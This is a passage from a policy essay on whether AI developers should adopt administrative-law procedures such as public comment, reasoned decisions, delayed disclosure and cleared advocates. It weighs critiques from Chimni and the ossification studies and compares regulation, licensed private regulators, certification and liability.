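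Chimni concludes that global administrative law, without a matching concern for the content of rules, "may only legitimize unjust laws and institutions". An AI developer could similarly consult hundreds of people on the wording of its bioweapons threshold without ever asking whether a company should decide how much risk strangers have to bear.

Harlow (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, looked for a common set of principles in national administrative law, free-trade values, human rights and the World Bank's idea of good governance, and concluded that a universal set was hard to identify and "not especially desirable". Harlow argues that administrative law is mainly a Western construct that protects Western interests, and that developing it through tribunals turns political questions into legal ones. All five developers compared here belong to American companies, so holding them to American-style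 procedure might add a second layer of American influence.

The field's founders accepted much of this. Kingsbury and colleagues called it "certainly plausible" that global institutions help rich countries and dominant classes stay dominant. They acknowledged that most proposals for accountability would mainly benefit people, businesses and governments in the North, and thought it might be more urgent to bring developing countries into global decision-making than to give the affluent another way to exert influence.

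The best general reply is in *Good Governance at the Supranational Scale* (Esty, 2006), which concedes that procedure cannot fully make up for missing elections but argues that authority can also rest on expertise, stable rules, checks and balances, and open debate. When American agencies faced similar doubts in the 1930s, lawyers developed procedures that made the agencies' power more acceptable. Esty was less sure whether international organisations gain authority by adopting good procedures or adopt them to protect authority they already have. An AI company that wants to avoid regulation has an obvious motive to adopt them for the second reason.

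Chimni, whose own research covers the UN refugee agency, thought that better procedures there could help save the lives and liberty of hundreds of asylum seekers. In many countries the agency decides who counts as a refugee, and it received about 66,000 individual applications in 2001. Lawyers and charities complained that it used secret evidence and rejected people without telling them why. In September 2005 the agency published standards that recognised the need for reasons and legal aid, although the charities saw too little progress on secret evidence and independent appeals.

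Procedure can do this for refugees because a treaty already gives them rights. Chimni's first condition for useful procedure is substantive law that is just and protects human rights. The others include money for poorer participants, access to information, independent monitors and active campaigners. AI has some monitors and campaigners, such as METR and the Midas Project, but no law sets how much catastrophic risk a developer may impose on the public.

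Procedure alone therefore leaves the most important decision with the company. Without the procedures, the company would still make that decision, and outsiders would know less about how. Chimni's objection matters most when legislators are deciding what to require. If they treat a well-run consultation as a substitute for setting a limit on risk, the consultation will have done harm.

### How much does it slow things down?

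Since about 1990, many American scholars have complained that rule-making has "ossified". They argue that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many demands to notice and comment that agencies take years to make a rule or avoid making one.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checked this against the rules that the US Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990, comparing the years before 1976, when ossification had supposedly not yet started, with the years after. The evidence for serious or widespread ossification was "mixed at best". Even in the later period, agencies issued many rules fairly quickly. An earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), covered every active federal rule-making agency from 1983 to 2006 and reached a similar result. It also found signs that procedural constraints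 might speed rules up, though this effect seemed to fade or reverse for proposals that had been pending a long time.

Two older studies also found little evidence that review hinders agencies. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong's 1992 analysis of 150 environmental rules, which found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, cites William Jordan's 2000 study of 71 cases involving rules that courts had sent back. Jordan concluded that judicial review "did not significantly impede agencies" in pursuing their goals.

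Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, accepts the Yackees' figures but not their conclusion. Of the 2,718 rules in their 1950–1990 data, the department finished most within a year of proposing them and the vast majority within two. Pierce objects that most rules are uncontroversial, and that ossification affects only the hundred or so highest-stakes rules each year.

Pierce also argues that the Yackees began measuring too late in the process, because an agency may work on a rule for years before it publishes a proposal. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution and found that the Environmental Protection Agency took about four years to reach a proposal and another year and a half to finish. Pierce applies this ratio to the Interior Department and estimates that a rule finished two years after its proposal took about seven years in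 total. The estimate is rough because pollution rules may need much more preparation than most of the Interior Department's work. Pierce also admits that most studies of major rules have examined only one or a few of them.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because agencies finish ordinary rules quickly but take years on some contested ones. A capability threshold for biological weapons would probably be contested, so the Yackees' averages are only somewhat reassuring about delay.

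The cause of the delay matters more for AI developers than its average length. Pierce mainly blames the courts. Agencies expect lawsuits, so they write proposals that run to scores or hundreds of pages and try to anticipate every objection. A developer that voluntarily posted a draft for 60 days wouldn't face that threat and could work much faster, but it could also ignore good comments without consequences. If it accepted binding review like ICANN's, its lawyers would write more defensively and some of the delay would return.

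Pierce's example of fast regulation comes from the 1850s, when exploding steamboat boilers were killing many passengers. Congress created a board of inspectors to write safety rules and license the people who ran the boilers. Courts could not review the board's actions, and the only procedure Congress required was that the board state its reasons. Pierce credits the board with doing what was needed within five years. This suggests that giving reasons takes little time compared with the other duties. But the board got its power and its task from Congress, whereas a developer chooses its own.

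Even 60 days can be too long in an emergency, and American agencies often use the exceptions that let them issue rules without prior comment. Using data on federal rule-making from 1983 to 2003, O'Connell (2007) found that such rules had become more common. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. When agencies invited comments afterwards, they did not always answer them.

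A developer would face the same temptation to call every change urgent. It could limit this by making emergency changes expire after, say, 90 days unless it had taken and answered comments by then. For less urgent changes, a comment period would mostly force the company to publish its edits in batches. Anthropic could have combined some of the five versions of its framework that it released in five months.

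### Who would use the procedures?

Chimni expects large corporations to make the best use of global administrative law because they can pay for it, and American evidence supports this. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the Yackees analysed about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Comments from businesses influenced the final rules more than comments from others did, and this influence was greater when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments. Companies may have had more influence because they sent better data, not because officials were biased, but better data also costs money.

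The study of 90 air pollution rules found a similar imbalance. Industry submitted about four-fifths of the comments and public interest groups about 4%. The gap was wider before the agency published its proposals, when industry had more than a hundred times as many informal contacts with officials as public interest groups did.

The best reply to the objection is that cancelling the open comment period would have left only the private conversations that came before it. Industry's advantage was roughly twenty to one in the comment period and several times larger in those conversations. Developers that consult experts of their own choosing are now at the private stage, and *Taming governance with legality?* warns that global regulators' "publics" tend to consist of informed but privileged players.

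An open consultation on a safety framework would have its own imbalance. Because the developer writes the rule, the best-funded commenters would probably be its large customers and its competitors. Customers may want weaker filters because filters interrupt their work. A software company will notice if it loses an hour a day to false alarms, but nobody knows in advance whether they would die in a pandemic that the filters could help prevent. This difference makes what Stewart calls disregard, the neglect of weaker groups, especially likely.

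The number of comments can also mislead. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced millions of the fake comments, and one college student had submitted more than seven million on the other side. AI now makes it easy to write millions of distinct comments, so a developer should judge comments by their arguments and evidence, not by their number.

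Inviting poorer countries does not by itself give them influence. According to figures Chimni cites, developing countries made up about 75% of ISO's members but held only 2% or 3% of the committee chairs and secretariat posts. Even a country that helps shape a standard may not be able to afford to apply it. Sri Lanka's government estimated that training the country's 70,000 spice traders to meet food safety standards would cost $1.95 million, but it had a budget of $24,000.

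Paying participants' costs can reduce the problem. California's utilities regulator orders power companies to pay the costs of consumer groups whose evidence contributes substantially to a decision. An AI developer could fund hospital associations and health ministries on the same terms, preferably through an independent body so that the company doesn't choose which of its critics get paid.

### What can stay secret?

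A full explanation of why a model is dangerous can help someone misuse it, and details of how a company trains its models can help competitors catch up. Administrative law has long made exceptions for similar problems. Yackee and Yackee note that American notice-and-comment requirements do not apply to rules on military or foreign affairs.

Disclosure can come later, as it does at the US central bank. The bank's interest-rate committee announces each decision at once, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases full transcripts after about five years. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that the committee could delay publishing its instructions to traders if immediate release would do significant harm. Five years would be far too long for AI, but a shorter delay might be enough, because a training method that gives a company an advantage today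 may be common knowledge in two years.

Some government decisions are already reviewed in secret. A special American court meets in secret to decide whether to approve certain kinds of surveillance, usually after hearing only from the government. Since 2015 the court has generally had to appoint an outside expert when a case raises a new or significant legal question, and the government must consider which important rulings it can publish. British courts sometimes use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the person it concerns. Once they have seen it, they usually can't discuss the case with that person, which makes the evidence hard to answer.

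Kingsbury and colleagues give arguments for both lighter and stricter procedures when officials make decisions at the global level. The need for confidentiality and speed may justify lighter procedures, but global decisions are harder for outsiders to see and influence informally, which may justify stricter ones. Both arguments apply to AI developers, which could publish less about dangerous details if they gave reviewers more access to those details.

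| What the developer wants to protect | Lighter duty that could apply |
|---|---|
| Working attacks, jailbreaks and biological details | A cleared reviewer sees everything and publishes only a conclusion |
| Training methods and forecasts of future models | Review now, with publication after a fixed period unless the reviewer agrees to an extension |
| Emergency changes to security | Act first, then take comments before an expiry date |
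| Capability thresholds and the level of risk the company accepts | None; ordinary notice and comment, because publishing them rarely helps an attacker |

A review closed to the public would need an advocate for affected outsiders, since neither the company nor an ordinary auditor represents them. For example, a retired public health official with security clearance could question the developer's evidence on behalf of hospitals. The public would still have to trust the advocate, as readers of METR's redacted reviews of Anthropic had to trust METR. That trust is easier to justify if the developer cannot choose or dismiss the advocate.

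### Other ways to hold developers to account

Even good procedures leave the developer in charge of its own rules. Four other approaches would give some of that control to the state, private regulators, courts or customers.

| Approach | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Direct public regulation | Rules get a legal mandate, and people can comment on them and challenge the regulator | People abroad have little say, and the regulator depends on developers for information |
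| Licensed private regulators | Developers no longer judge themselves, and government sets the goals | The regulators need the developers' business, and outsiders have no part in choosing them |
| Certification in return for protection from liability | Someone independent checks how careful the developer is | Some victims lose a legal claim, and careless developers can stay out |
| Liability and the market | Injured people can take a company to court without asking an official to act | Compensation comes after the harm and may be far too small |

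Direct regulation has the best claim to legitimacy, since an elected legislature decides how much risk is acceptable and courts can check the agency. Its main practical weakness is that regulators lack information. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that most of what governments know is what companies have chosen to tell them. Researchers can buy a car and take it apart, but academics can't reproduce the largest AI models. State laws now require some disclosure, though developers still control most of the evidence.

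Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of frontier models in 2023. Developers would have to disclose each model's size, training data, safety tests and known dangers to the government before offering it in the country. The information would not be made public, and developers would not yet have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that bought access to a model would have to check that it was registered, which would help enforce the disclosure rule on foreign developers too.

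Officials could also use the register to halt a model's use quickly by suspending its registration, but this would give them a great deal of power. The American government already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 without published criteria, so a register would need its own rules on giving reasons and hearing appeals.

Hadfield's idea of regulatory markets would leave the daily work of regulation to private companies. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, license regulators and require each developer to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve those outcomes, and the government could take away the licence of any that failed. Competition could produce better tests sooner than an agency would. It could also reward leniency, since a developer can move its business to an easier regulator, and the government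 would struggle to tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one before a catastrophe happened. The government could watch for earlier signs, such as how often a known attack succeeds against the systems of a regulator's clients.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also proposes that private bodies compete under government oversight, but developers would join voluntarily, in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt fast enough. The private bodies would check that a developer met a heightened standard of care. They would assess the whole company, including models it used only internally, because individual models change almost every week.

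This bargain would give companies a reason to accept outside checks without forcing them to, but it would also limit the legal claims of people harmed by their models. If criminals used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could lose its claim against the company, even though it had no part in the agreement. Congress could reduce this unfairness by letting people like the hospital's managers challenge a certificate before any attack, or by requiring certified developers to pay into a compensation fund.

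Relying on liability and the market avoids having to write detailed rules in advance. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and insurers and large customers may demand evidence of safety. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents that it would not otherwise have published. But an injured person must show that the company's carelessness caused the injury, which may be difficult after a cyberattack that used several tools.

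Some catastrophes would cause more damage than a company could pay for. As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that came close to disaster, so that a company pays for the larger risk while it still can. This would address some dangers before they killed many people, but only if a warning accident happened first and someone could prove how close it came to disaster.
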